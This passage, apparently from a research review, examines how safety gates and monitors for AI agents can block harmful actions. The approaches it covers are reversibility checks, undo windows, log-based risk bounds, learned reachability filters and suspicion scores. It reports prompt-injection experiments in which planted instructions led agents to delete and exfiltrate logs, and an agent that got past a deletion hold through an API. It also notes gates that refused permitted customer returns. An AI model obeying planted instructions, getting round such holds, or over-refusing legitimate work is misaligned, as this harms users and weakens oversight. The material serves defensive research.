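
Waghmare and Sufi also applied their gate to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, 29 of which could be tied to a particular action. The gate would have required a person's approval before all 29 actions. A much simpler rule, which requires approval before any action that writes data, would have required it before 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

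All 11 additional catches, which took nine extra requests, come from the way the gate treats web pages. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the agent can put stolen data in the page's address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching web pages as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule, and made four fewer requests. The benefit in this test therefore came from recognising one route for disclosure, and the finer grades of reversibility added almost nothing.

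Nobody reran the agents, so the replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions. The user would have had to approve something in 651 of the 770 successful ordinary runs, or about 85 per cent, and a person who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading.

### Searching for an inverse action

A gate could also check whether an action is reversible by searching for other actions that would undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this without relying on a language model's judgement. An expert first lists which tools undo which, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, the gate searches this list for a sequence of calls that would reverse it.

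Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation that loses something (such as a cancellation with a fee) scores less, and a step with an irreversible or external effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0 even if the other nine are harmless. The gate blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists. Because only the lowest score counts, ten cancellation fees score the same as one, although they cost ten times as much.

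Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the two strongest lost points. On the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often refused returns and exchanges in the shop tasks, though customers may be entitled to request them.

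The search for inverses probably did not produce the gains. In another test with one airline model, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline's list contains none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps some of these tasks require no change, so a gate that refuses almost everything does well on them. The gate never carried out an inverse sequence or simulated the state after the call, so nobody knows how many of the planned recoveries would have worked. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

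### Whether a correction can make up for an email

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing outside the agent, those with an exact inverse, those that somebody can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. The paper deals with users who change their instructions while the agent is working. If the agent has already done something irreversible that conflicts with the new instructions, no plan can fully satisfy them. This follows directly from the definitions, but it has a useful consequence. Better tools can make actions easier to undo, for example by offering a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last, but a better model can't do so once an action has been taken.

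In an experiment with simulated tools, an agent that received new instructions went back only as far as the earliest action that conflicted with them. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting from scratch. A language model judged the results about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the delivery of content to an outsider as irreversible, even if somebody later deletes the message. Each view fits some emails. If the message gave the wrong time for a meeting, a prompt correction repairs nearly everything that matters. If it contained an access token, the company can cancel it, provided nobody has used it yet. If it contained a patient's medical records, neither a correction nor a cancellation can undo the disclosure. All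 three emails may come from the same tool, so a monitor can't classify the call without reading the message and knowing who should see it.

### Creating time margins in software

The advice to change the tools also suggests the best argument against the fourth premise. A car's braking distance is unavoidable, but software designers can choose to create a delay. If a hosting company keeps every deleted database for 48 hours, a deletion first leads to a state in which the database is out of use but recoverable. The system enters the unsafe set only when the 48 hours are over and the loss becomes permanent.

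Let W be the length of this undo window, D the longest time before somebody discovers a mistaken deletion, and T the time needed to restore the data. The deletion is recoverable if:

> D + T < W.

This corresponds to the braking distance. If a program checks for missing databases every night and restoring one takes 6 hours, D + T is 30 hours, which leaves 18 hours to spare. If the company relies on its staff instead, they may not discover a deletion made at 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, when the data is already gone.

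A window like this again gives the monitor time to act before the loss becomes permanent. The monitor can track the time remaining and restore the database if nobody has confirmed the deletion, without assessing whether the deletion was sensible or why the agent proposed it. The customers may still have an outage in the meantime, so the argument holds only if the designers define the harm as permanent loss and accept a temporary one.

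Other delays work similarly. A bank could hold each payment for a day so that the company could cancel a mistaken one. *Cordon* holds back an agent's file changes and messages until it has checked the whole task. It stopped the harmful effect in all 45 workflows designed to cause harm, while rules modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The workflows covered five kinds of transaction-level risk that *Cordon* was built to detect, so the result is weaker evidence about harms that its designers didn't anticipate.

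*CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, requires every tool to save a snapshot of what an undo will need before it changes anything. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies the structure and all the rows, because there would be nothing left to copy afterwards. The system discards the saved data once the agent's session commits its changes, so it cannot undo them after that.

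Few systems offer anything like this. Ding and colleagues found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and mechanisms for undoing effects on the outside world were rarer. But the number of one-step harms an agent can do depends on how its tools handle deletions and payments, so it could differ greatly between two companies in the same business. To that extent, the fourth premise describes how people have built the tools.

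### Where the margins fail

An undo window protects data only if the agent can't remove it. If the agent can empty the bin or delete the backups, those calls become the one-step harms, and the monitor has to test each one. The window must also cover every way to cause the same effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's 48-hour hold by using the programming interface.

Restoring a snapshot can do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four test files, while a procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both had changed the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

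The same thing happened in a database, where the agent created a table, somebody else added a row, and the undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have reported a perfect recovery. A longer undo window gives other people more time to add work that a crude restoration would destroy. A monitor therefore has to check an undo, like any other action, against the state at the time the undo runs.

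A system also can't hold back a call if the agent needs the reply. An agent arranging a trip may need the flight's confirmed arrival time before it can book a hotel. If the flight booking waits in an outbox until the end of the task, the agent has to guess the time or stop.

All these devices fail once information has reached someone who shouldn't have it. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because the company never lost its own copy. Once *Cordon* has sent a message, it can only keep a record and try to compensate. *CoAgent* classifies external mail and payments as unrecoverable and does not allow them until the agents ahead in its order have committed their work.

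A delay before sending a message gives time to look up missing facts, such as whether an address belongs to a customer. But the countdown that worked for the deleted database doesn't work here. When nobody responds, a monitor can safely restore a database by default, since the owner can delete it again. Cancelling every unconfirmed message would stop a customer service agent from doing its job, and sending them by default would only postpone the disclosure. Somebody or something has to judge whether this recipient should have this information. The fourth premise is therefore largely correct for disclosure, except for secrets such as tokens and passwords that their owner can replace in time.

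### When stopping does harm

Many agent designs use stopping as the backup. Baheri and Wei, for instance, assume that halting leads to a safe state from anywhere that isn't already unsafe. This is reasonable for an agent reading files, but less so for one halfway through a change.

Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts to a new database. It copies each account and then deletes it from the old database, which the website uses until the move is complete. If the monitor stops the agent after 60,000 accounts, those 60,000 customers can't log in. They stay locked out until a person works out what happened, whereas the agent might have ended the outage in ten minutes by finishing the move.

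The monitor may be unable to determine how far the agent got. If a crash interrupts *Cordon* during a command and only part of the work has been recorded, the system requests a manual review because it can't determine how much of the command took effect.

Backup controllers for machines raise the same problem. A car on an empty road can brake to a stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to keep it flying. The designers can make the account move safe to stop by changing the order of the work. The agent copies all the accounts first, the website switches to the new database in a single step, and the agent deletes the old accounts a week later. The monitor can then stop the agent at any point without preventing any customer from logging in.

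## Rebuilding the switching condition from logs and learned models

The four premises make it hard to reproduce the switching condition exactly, but a substitute might manage with less information. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 are the most complete attempts to build one. Baheri and Wei use an agent's logs to compute an upper bound on the probability of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use recorded runs to estimate how likely one particular agent is to stay safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a small language model called ReGuard to recognise when harm is still avoidable and to steer away from it. The systems replace the parts of the original test as follows:

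| System | Instead of the full state | Instead of a dynamics model | Instead of a reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | A few true-or-false facts | Ranges around the frequencies in the logs | The highest chance of harm that any agent could cause |
| ProbGuard | A few true-or-false facts | Frequencies for one agent and its surroundings together | The estimated chance that this agent causes harm |
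| ReGuard | The text that the agent reads | Practice in a simulator | A learned score for whether harm is still avoidable |

### A short list of facts

In a preprint from October 2026, Baheri and Wei describe the software by its abstract state, a short list of true-or-false facts that the monitor derives from the transcript. In their main example, an agent that works with files, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected folder, has permission to write, has received confirmation for the change, and has already made a destructive call. The agent has six types of call: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. Halting serves as the backup because it ends the task and hands control to a person.

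Four true-or-false facts give 16 abstract states, and combining each state with each of the six types of call gives 96 pairs. A computer can easily check all of them. The gate is then a list of permitted calls for each abstract state, and halting is always permitted.

Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

1. The next abstract state depends only on the present abstract state and the call, and nothing else in the transcript makes a difference. (This is the Markov assumption.)
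2. Harm is permanent once it has happened.
3. Halting is safe in every state where no harm has happened yet.
4. A call has the same effects whichever agent makes it.

Treating harm as permanent is cautious because it can overstate the risk but not understate it. Designers can often arrange the work so that halting is safe, although it was not safe in the half-finished move of customer accounts. It is also reasonable to assume that a file system responds the same way to every agent, but a colleague might approve one agent's requests without reading them and check another's carefully.

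The Markov assumption, discussed below, is the most demanding. The monitor must also be able to work out the facts from the transcript. In the staging example, it can use a fact such as "this database is in production" only if a query has already put the answer in the transcript.

### One bound for every agent

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that call a in abstract state s leads to abstract state s′. Let V_k(s) be the highest chance of harm that any agent could cause within k calls, starting from s. If somebody knew P, a computer could work out V one call at a time:

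> V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′), summing over every s′

V is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. In every other state, V₀ is 0 because no calls remain. At each step, the recursion then uses the permitted call with the highest chance of eventual harm.

The bound therefore covers any agent behind the gate. A language model may use the whole transcript, act at random or follow a stranger's instructions, but it can only choose among the permitted calls, and none of them can be worse than the maximum.

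Nobody knows P for real software, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs. For each pair of state and call, they count how often each outcome followed. They then consider every set of probabilities that lies close enough to those frequencies. If p̂ is the logged distribution, the candidates q are those whose total difference from p̂, added up over all outcomes, is at most

> β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) ),

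where n is the number of observations, m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. More observations make the range narrower. Call the range C(s, a). The recursion becomes:

> V̄_k(s) = max over permitted a, and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · V̄_{k−1}(s′)

It now assumes both the worst agent and the worst model that the logs leave plausible. The second maximum is easy to compute by moving up to β/2 of probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one.

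If V̄ is at most 0.05 at the start of a ten-call task and δ = 0.05, the certificate is that, with 95 per cent confidence based on the logs, no agent behind the gate has more than a 5 per cent chance of doing harm during the task. A company can replace its language model without recomputing anything, as long as the tools, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same.

If V̄ is too high, an algorithm removes permitted calls one by one until V̄ is low enough. The algorithm always succeeds eventually, because a gate that permits only halting has no risk. It tries to keep the agent's goal reachable, but it may not find the gate that blocks the fewest calls.

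The logs come from an agent whose earlier results influenced its later calls, so the number of observations of a call may depend on how the call turned out. Baheri and Wei handle this by fixing the number of observations in advance and discarding any extras. If a pair has too few observations, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown.

### Somebody still has to list the possible outcomes

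The logs record how often each outcome occurred, but they can't show what else could have happened, so Baheri and Wei require a list of possible outcomes for every pair.

This list is the set F(s, u) from the discussion of dynamics models, applied to abstract states. It may include outcomes that can't happen, but it must not leave out any that can. It is much easier to write because an engineer doesn't have to predict every bit on a disk. But someone still has to realise that deleting the folder `old` may also delete a shared company drive. If nobody does, the computed risk will be too low, however many logs there are.

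Once harm is on the list, it takes a lot of logged data to establish that harm is rare. Suppose an agent's logs contain 4,000 deletions, all harmless, and a deletion has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful. With 96 pairs and 95 per cent confidence, β is about 0.064, so the worst plausible model gives each deletion a 3.2 per cent chance of harm. Under that model, an agent that made ten deletions would have a 28 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

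With this formula, it would take about 158,000 harmless deletions to bring that below 5 per cent. A formula designed for outcomes that never occurred would require only about 1,500, so the choice of formula accounts for much of the larger number. Even 1,500 examples of every call in every state is a lot for a company with its own unusual tools to collect.

### The file-system sandbox

In Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox, the agent has to make an authorised change in the protected folder. Each read has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining confirmation, and 12 per cent of calls misfire. The agent can cause harm either by changing its permissions in the protected folder before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message.

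The logs came from 4,000 runs by a scripted agent that never took either route. Baheri and Wei used them to build five gates and then let a hostile agent try to do harm through each one. The figures are averages over 200 repetitions:

| How the gate uses the logs | Certified risk | Hostile agent's chance of harm | Share of pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
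| Certifies only the agent in the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Blocks anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's worst-case ranges | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The naive model used the observed frequencies directly as probabilities. It gave danger a probability of zero because the scripted agent had never done anything dangerous, and the hostile agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's gate stopped both routes by blocking only four of the 96 pairs. A competent agent finished the task 99 per cent of the time with any of the five gates in place.

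The certified risk of 0.00 almost certainly doesn't come from the frequencies. As the deletion example shows, 4,000 observations still leave about a 3 per cent chance of harm per call wherever harm is a listed outcome. The gate must have blocked every listed route to harm. A closure like the one computed for the deployment token would probably have found the same routes without any logs. Finding them automatically is still useful, because designers of hand-written gates have to notice harmful combinations of calls themselves.

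The frequencies matter more in a second experiment, in which an agent moves around a grid of 49 squares. Nine squares are unsafe, and 16 per cent of the agent's moves slip. With 12,000 logged runs, the certified risk was 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. Baheri and Wei also generated 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time. But the first gate blocked 50.5 per cent of all pairs. It would have blocked only 25.5 per cent if the method could have used the observations it discarded.

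Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the sandbox gate without rebuilding it. They used three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, each at two settings, and the scripted agent. Each of these seven agents did 150 runs. In 39 of these runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

Without the gate, the share of harmful runs ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent. With it, none of the 1,050 runs caused harm. If the sandbox follows its own rules and the gate has closed every route to harm, no run could have caused any, so the runs mainly confirm that the software worked. On statistics alone, 150 clean runs are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 2 per cent.

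The gate's effect on the agents' work is more informative. At its steadier setting, the largest model followed the hidden instruction to the point of harm in 31 of the 39 runs. The gate blocked 39 deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The middle model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because it had been changing permissions before asking for confirmation, and after a refusal it asked. The smallest model always began with the same forbidden call, never completed the task at its steadier setting, and eventually halted.

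### When the facts leave something out

The certificate's reliability depends on which facts are on the list. Suppose a company's logs show that one in 1,000 confirmed deletions outside the protected folder destroys live data. All of these accidents involved tokens from old configuration files, and half of the deletions that used such tokens destroyed live data. The list of facts doesn't include where a token came from.

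The certificate is badly wrong even though every frequency in these logs is correct. An agent that takes its tokens only from old configuration files will destroy live data half the time, while the recursion uses a rate near 0.1 per cent plus a statistical allowance. The agent doesn't need to be hostile for this to happen, as it may just have a different habit from the agent that produced the logs. A bound meant to hold for every agent therefore requires the Markov assumption to hold however the agent chooses its calls, not just on average.

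Baheri and Wei calculate the effect of a smaller violation. For any two transcripts with the same abstract state, followed by the same call, they add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. The largest such total is η. In the example, a token from an old file gives a 50 per cent chance of harm and any other token gives none, so η is 1.

A difference of η can move at most η/2 of probability onto the harmful outcome, and this can happen at each of T calls. The violation therefore adds at most

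> Tη/2

to the bound. To keep the addition under 0.05 over 10 calls, η must be at most 0.01. Over 100 calls, it must be at most 0.001. With η = 1, the formula adds 5 to a probability after only ten calls, so nothing remains of the guarantee.

Baheri and Wei also propose a test of whether the outcomes of a call differ according to the abstract state before the present one. In the sandbox, the test found no significant difference in any of the 15 pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the list, it found significant differences in 4 of 7 pairs, which shows that it can detect a missing fact.

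Baheri and Wei stress that the test can't show that nothing is missing. It checks only one step back, so it would miss a dependence on something the agent read twenty calls ago. It also can't cover calls that don't appear in the logs, which may be the dangerous ones. When Baheri and Wei included the previous call as well as the previous state, the number of rejections fell from four to two, because each comparison had less data.

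With so little data, the sandbox test is too noisy to establish whether η is below 0.01. It estimated a difference of about 0.08, which, if taken at face value, would add 0.42 to the bound over 10 calls, more than eight times the permitted risk of 0.05. The estimate isn't evidence of a violation, because it is well below 0.20, a level that randomly shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time.

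Detecting a difference of that size in a call that misfires 12 per cent of the time would take about 32,000 observations after each of two histories, or about 3.2 million for tasks of 100 calls. Those observations would test only one pair of histories, and an agent's transcripts contain an enormous number of such pairs.

Designers can add facts to the list, such as where each token came from, but each extra fact can double the number of states. Twenty facts and six types of call would make over six million pairs of state and call type, and each pair an agent might use needs its own observations or a block. Many combinations never occur in practice, but the number of pairs still grows in the same way that made grids impractical for aircraft.

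### A chain that includes the agent

ProbGuard also describes the situation with a few true-or-false facts. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

Wang, Wei and colleagues record a number of runs and count how often each combination of facts follows each other one. In their example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, or 16.85 per cent. These percentages form a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next. If H(s) is the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s, then outside the unsafe states, where H is 1:

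> H(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · H(s′)

At each step the monitor looks up the chance of staying safe, 1 − H(s), and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. The monitor can stop the agent or prompt it again with a warning added.

Baheri and Wei's recursion contains a call a and a maximum over calls. The recursion here has neither, because the chain mixes the agent's choices with the behaviour of its surroundings. Suppose the present robot leaves the kitchen 5 per cent of the time when the stove is on, and its replacement leaves half the time. The old chain would then greatly underestimate the danger, even though the kitchen hasn't changed.

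Wang, Wei and colleagues call ProbGuard "policy-agnostic", and the method does work for any kind of agent whose states can be recorded. But the numbers it learns describe only the agent that produced the runs. A new model, a new prompt or even the monitor's own warnings could change the agent's behaviour enough to make those numbers wrong. In an extreme case from the sandbox table, the certificate that covered only the scripted agent was useless against a hostile one.

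ProbGuard is useful where a worst-case bound would block nearly everything. An agent with access to a stove could always start a fire, so the worst-case condition would keep it out of the kitchen. ProbGuard instead estimates how likely this agent is to cause harm from its current state, and can warn several steps ahead.

### Warnings on the road and in the kitchen

Wang, Wei and colleagues first tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator. Apollo, a system that combines neural networks and hand-written rules but contains no language model, controlled the vehicle. They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs per scenario, then measured how long before a collision or traffic offence the warning came.

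The paper reports warnings of up to 38.66 seconds, but that figure comes from the strictest setting, in which the monitor intervened whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 70 per cent. At that setting, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 50 per cent, it raised false alarms in three-quarters of the safe runs. Only the 30 per cent setting gave no false alarms.

At that setting, the average warning ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios, and in three of them it was less than a second. The braking car described earlier needed four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. ProbGuard takes 0.1 seconds to make its calculation, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would come too late to act on.

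The household test did use a language model, GPT-4o mini from 2024. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stops the agent below a 30% chance of staying safe | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stops it below 50% | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stops it below 70% | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stops it below 90% | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warns it below 90% | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Stopping the agent early made it very safe, but it then completed only a tenth of its tasks. Warning it was a much better compromise, removing about two-thirds of the unsafe behaviour while keeping about four-fifths of the completed tasks. As with the predictive guardrails, it is unclear how much of this came from accurate predictions, because the experiment did not compare them with random warnings.

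The chains don't come with a guarantee either. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that limiting the error to 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task, and that a weaker guarantee would take between 185 and 1,016 for each driving scenario. They used 30 in both cases, and say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful, not to certify it. They also name the Markov assumption as a threat to their results. More runs would not reduce that threat, because the guarantee covers errors in the frequencies but not a poorly chosen list of facts.

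### Reachability inside a learned model

With ReGuard, no one has to choose the facts by hand. The idea comes from robotics, where some kinds of harm are also very hard to model. Engineers have good equations for a robot arm, but it is much harder to write equations for a bag of food that might spill.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a learned world model instead. Their method has four parts:

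1. A neural network compresses the robot's observations into a latent state, a list of numbers meant to contain whatever matters.
2. A second network predicts how the latent state will change after each action.
3. A classifier decides which latent states count as failures.
4. A program practises inside these predictions and learns a safety value for each latent state, much as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one for each physical state.

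At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If that state's value is high enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a learned backup takes over. In tests on a real robot, the filter helped prevent spills whether a learned controller or a person was steering. Nakamura and colleagues left theoretical and statistical assurances for later work.

Such assurances are hard to give because the whole calculation happens inside the learned model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data had no examples of the car entering one of them, and the model predicted that a car entering that region would suddenly jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive into the region.

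Their solution is to train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the robot avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. They set the disagreement threshold so that familiar situations rarely trigger it. Their statistical guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will notice every unfamiliar danger.

The latent state may also leave out facts relevant to safety. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), latent safety filters generally assume that everything relevant to safety is observable in the latent state. But an ordinary camera image, for example, doesn't show whether a pan is hot. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can then have the same latent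 state, so the filter has to treat them alike. A filter strict enough to reject the unsafe state also rejects the safe one. The same problem arose with the staging database.

For this reason, a certificate for the latent state doesn't automatically apply to the real system. Real states that share a latent state can differ in safety, so the certificate also needs a margin for that difference. Someone has to know how large the difference can be, much as users of Baheri and Wei's method have to know η.

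### Predicting offensive text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the idea to the text a language model writes. Their system, BRT-Align, treats writing as movement from one state to the next. Each state is a list of numbers from inside the model after it produces a token (a word or part of a word), and the unsafe set consists of offensive replies. The system learns to estimate whether the reply will become offensive if the model continues.

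This is a favourable case because the language model itself supplies the dynamics. Karnik and Bansal assume that it always outputs its most likely next token, so each text has only one possible continuation. The reachable set is then a single path, and BRT-Align predicts that path instead of guarding against every path an agent could take. The numbers also cover only one token, so they may omit information from earlier in the text that affects the continuation.

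On average, the more cautious version warned 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text was complete. With Llama 2, it flagged 98.5 per cent of the replies that ended up offensive, but also 25 per cent of those that didn't. On one set of prompts, about 14 per cent of Llama 2's replies were offensive. If the same accuracy holds there, around six in ten warnings would be false alarms.

BRT-Align can also shift the model's internal state towards a safer continuation. The more cautious version turned between 54 and 85 per cent of offensive replies into acceptable ones, depending on the model. However, the classifier that defined offensiveness during training also scored the results. Some replies also stopped making sense, such as one that asked the reader how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

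Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that they tested only offensive language. An agent's tool calls may do harm without containing any offensive language, and their consequences happen outside the model. BRT-Align shows that warnings can come several tokens early, but it doesn't supply a dynamics model for software.

### ReGuard's learned switch

Pandya and colleagues apply the method to agents whose actions do have outside consequences. ReGuard is a fine-tuned, one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. It reads a text description of the situation and scores each possible action by how close the agent will come to harm if ReGuard chooses all later actions to avoid that harm. If the agent's proposed action scores too low, ReGuard replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

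ReGuard learns these scores by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, the simulator returns the distance from harm, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle or the amount left in a shopping budget. ReGuard needs this distance only during training, so it can later work from text alone. The safety value used for machines is calculated for the worst possible disturbance, but ReGuard's formula averages over possible next outcomes, so a rare disaster may have little effect on the score.

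In the main test, a simulated car has to pass two obstacles without leaving the road. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs when it drove by itself. A similar program with access to the car's true state did so in 85.2 per cent. The text included the car's position, heading and distances to the obstacles, so very little was hidden. An office agent would usually have far less information.

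GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached the goal in 39.5 per cent of runs, and GPT-4o, from 2024, in 31.7 per cent. Pandya and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and neither model had task-specific training, while ReGuard had trained for 66 hours. These results are weak evidence of what newer models could do with more reasoning.

ReGuard was much better at recognising safe actions than dangerous ones. It correctly accepted 99 per cent of the proposals from which its own driving could avoid a crash. It rejected only 56 per cent of the proposals from which it could not (a true-negative rate of 0.56) and accepted the other 44 per cent. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates its ability to recover. This is the worst kind of error for a switching condition, because the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge past the point where the backup could avoid a crash.

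Another result supports looking ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained a different monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a backup that drove almost as well as the program with access to the true state. Success rates barely improved because the monitor switched to the backup too late. ReGuard did better because it had jointly learned when to switch and how to recover.

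In a further test, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only in danger, the share of failed runs fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, it fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. But Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct action in advance, so this test measures how well it persuaded the driver, and real people may react differently.

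### A shopping cart as a test of software

Only one of ReGuard's tests resembles ordinary work in software. An agent has to get a shopping cart below a budget of 50 dollars before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. If it removes cheap items first, it may use up its removals while the cart is still over budget. No harm has been done at that point because nobody has paid, but the agent can no longer meet the budget. The task therefore has a real recoverable set, which contains the states from which the agent can still get the cart below 50 dollars.

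ReGuard succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts (87.5 per cent), and so did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded from five. A difference of two carts is far too small to show that the method works for shopping, let alone for other software.

Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for ReGuard. They suggest that statistical checks after training could supply one, but they haven't run these checks. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of harm, so a user who wanted a different definition would have to retrain it. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this retraining for robots with a filter that accepts a new definition of failure while it runs and counts latent states as failures if they are similar enough to it.

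The biggest obstacle, which Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge, is that ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably detects harm. For the shopping cart, the simulator only has to add up the prices. To detect lost files, it could compare a sandbox copy of the disk before and after the agent acts. For an agent that answers customers' emails, the simulator would have to determine whether each recipient should have received the information in each message. If such a simulator existed, the gate could run the same check on real messages before the agent sends them, and ReGuard would have much less to learn.

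## Judging suspicion when consequences cannot be computed

A monitor that can't determine what an email will lead to can still estimate whether the agent should send it. This estimate, called a suspicion score, is how likely an action is to be harmful, unauthorised or ill-intended, judged without computing its consequences. The score usually comes from a language model that reads the proposed tool call and some or all of the transcript, then returns a probability or a verdict of "allow" or "block". The conclusion of the four-premise argument is that a monitor for a language model agent has to rely on such a score.

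### Harm, authorisation and intent

A suspicion score may estimate whether an action is harmful, whether it is unauthorised, or whether the agent has bad intent, and any one of these can be true without the others. If a user tells an agent to delete ten years of his own photographs, the deletion is harmful but authorised. If the agent tidies a colleague's folder that nobody mentioned, the action is unauthorised but may do no harm. An agent planning sabotage might begin by reading a file it is allowed to read, in which case only its intent would be wrong.

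Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go beyond what the user allowed because it is too eager to help, misjudge what its action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file, or pursue a goal of its own. Only the last involves an agent that means harm, and Anthropic writes that it doesn't currently see this in practice. Anthropic's monitor is supposed to block the action in all four cases, so it mainly has to judge whether the user authorised the action.

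Better prediction can't settle that question. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) gives an example from security testing, in which companies pay people to look for weaknesses in their systems. An agent is allowed to read the helpdesk tickets that one analyst's account can see, but not to change who owns a ticket. It finds an internal web address that would assign a hidden ticket to the analyst, and proposes to call it. The immediate effect is obvious, and the call is a violation only because the user's request rules it out, whereas another client might have wanted this test.

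The request helps define the unsafe set in the switching condition, so an agent's unsafe set can change with every request, while a car's stays much the same on every trip. A person or system has to work out the agent's unsafe set from a few sentences of ordinary language.

### Why the score depends on the agent

The test for machines assumes the worst possible controller, so it would block nearly every message from an agent that answers customers' emails. To let this agent work, a monitor has to permit calls that a hostile agent could misuse and assume that this agent will rarely misuse them.

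Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters:

> odds that a flagged call is harmful = (harmful calls ÷ harmless calls) × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of harmful calls that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags. Both rates depend on the agent, including the work it does and what its harmful calls look like. Neither rate appears in the condition F(s, u) ⊆ K.

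Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful calls and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and misses one harmful call. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding the nine harmful calls takes about 34 hours. For half the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

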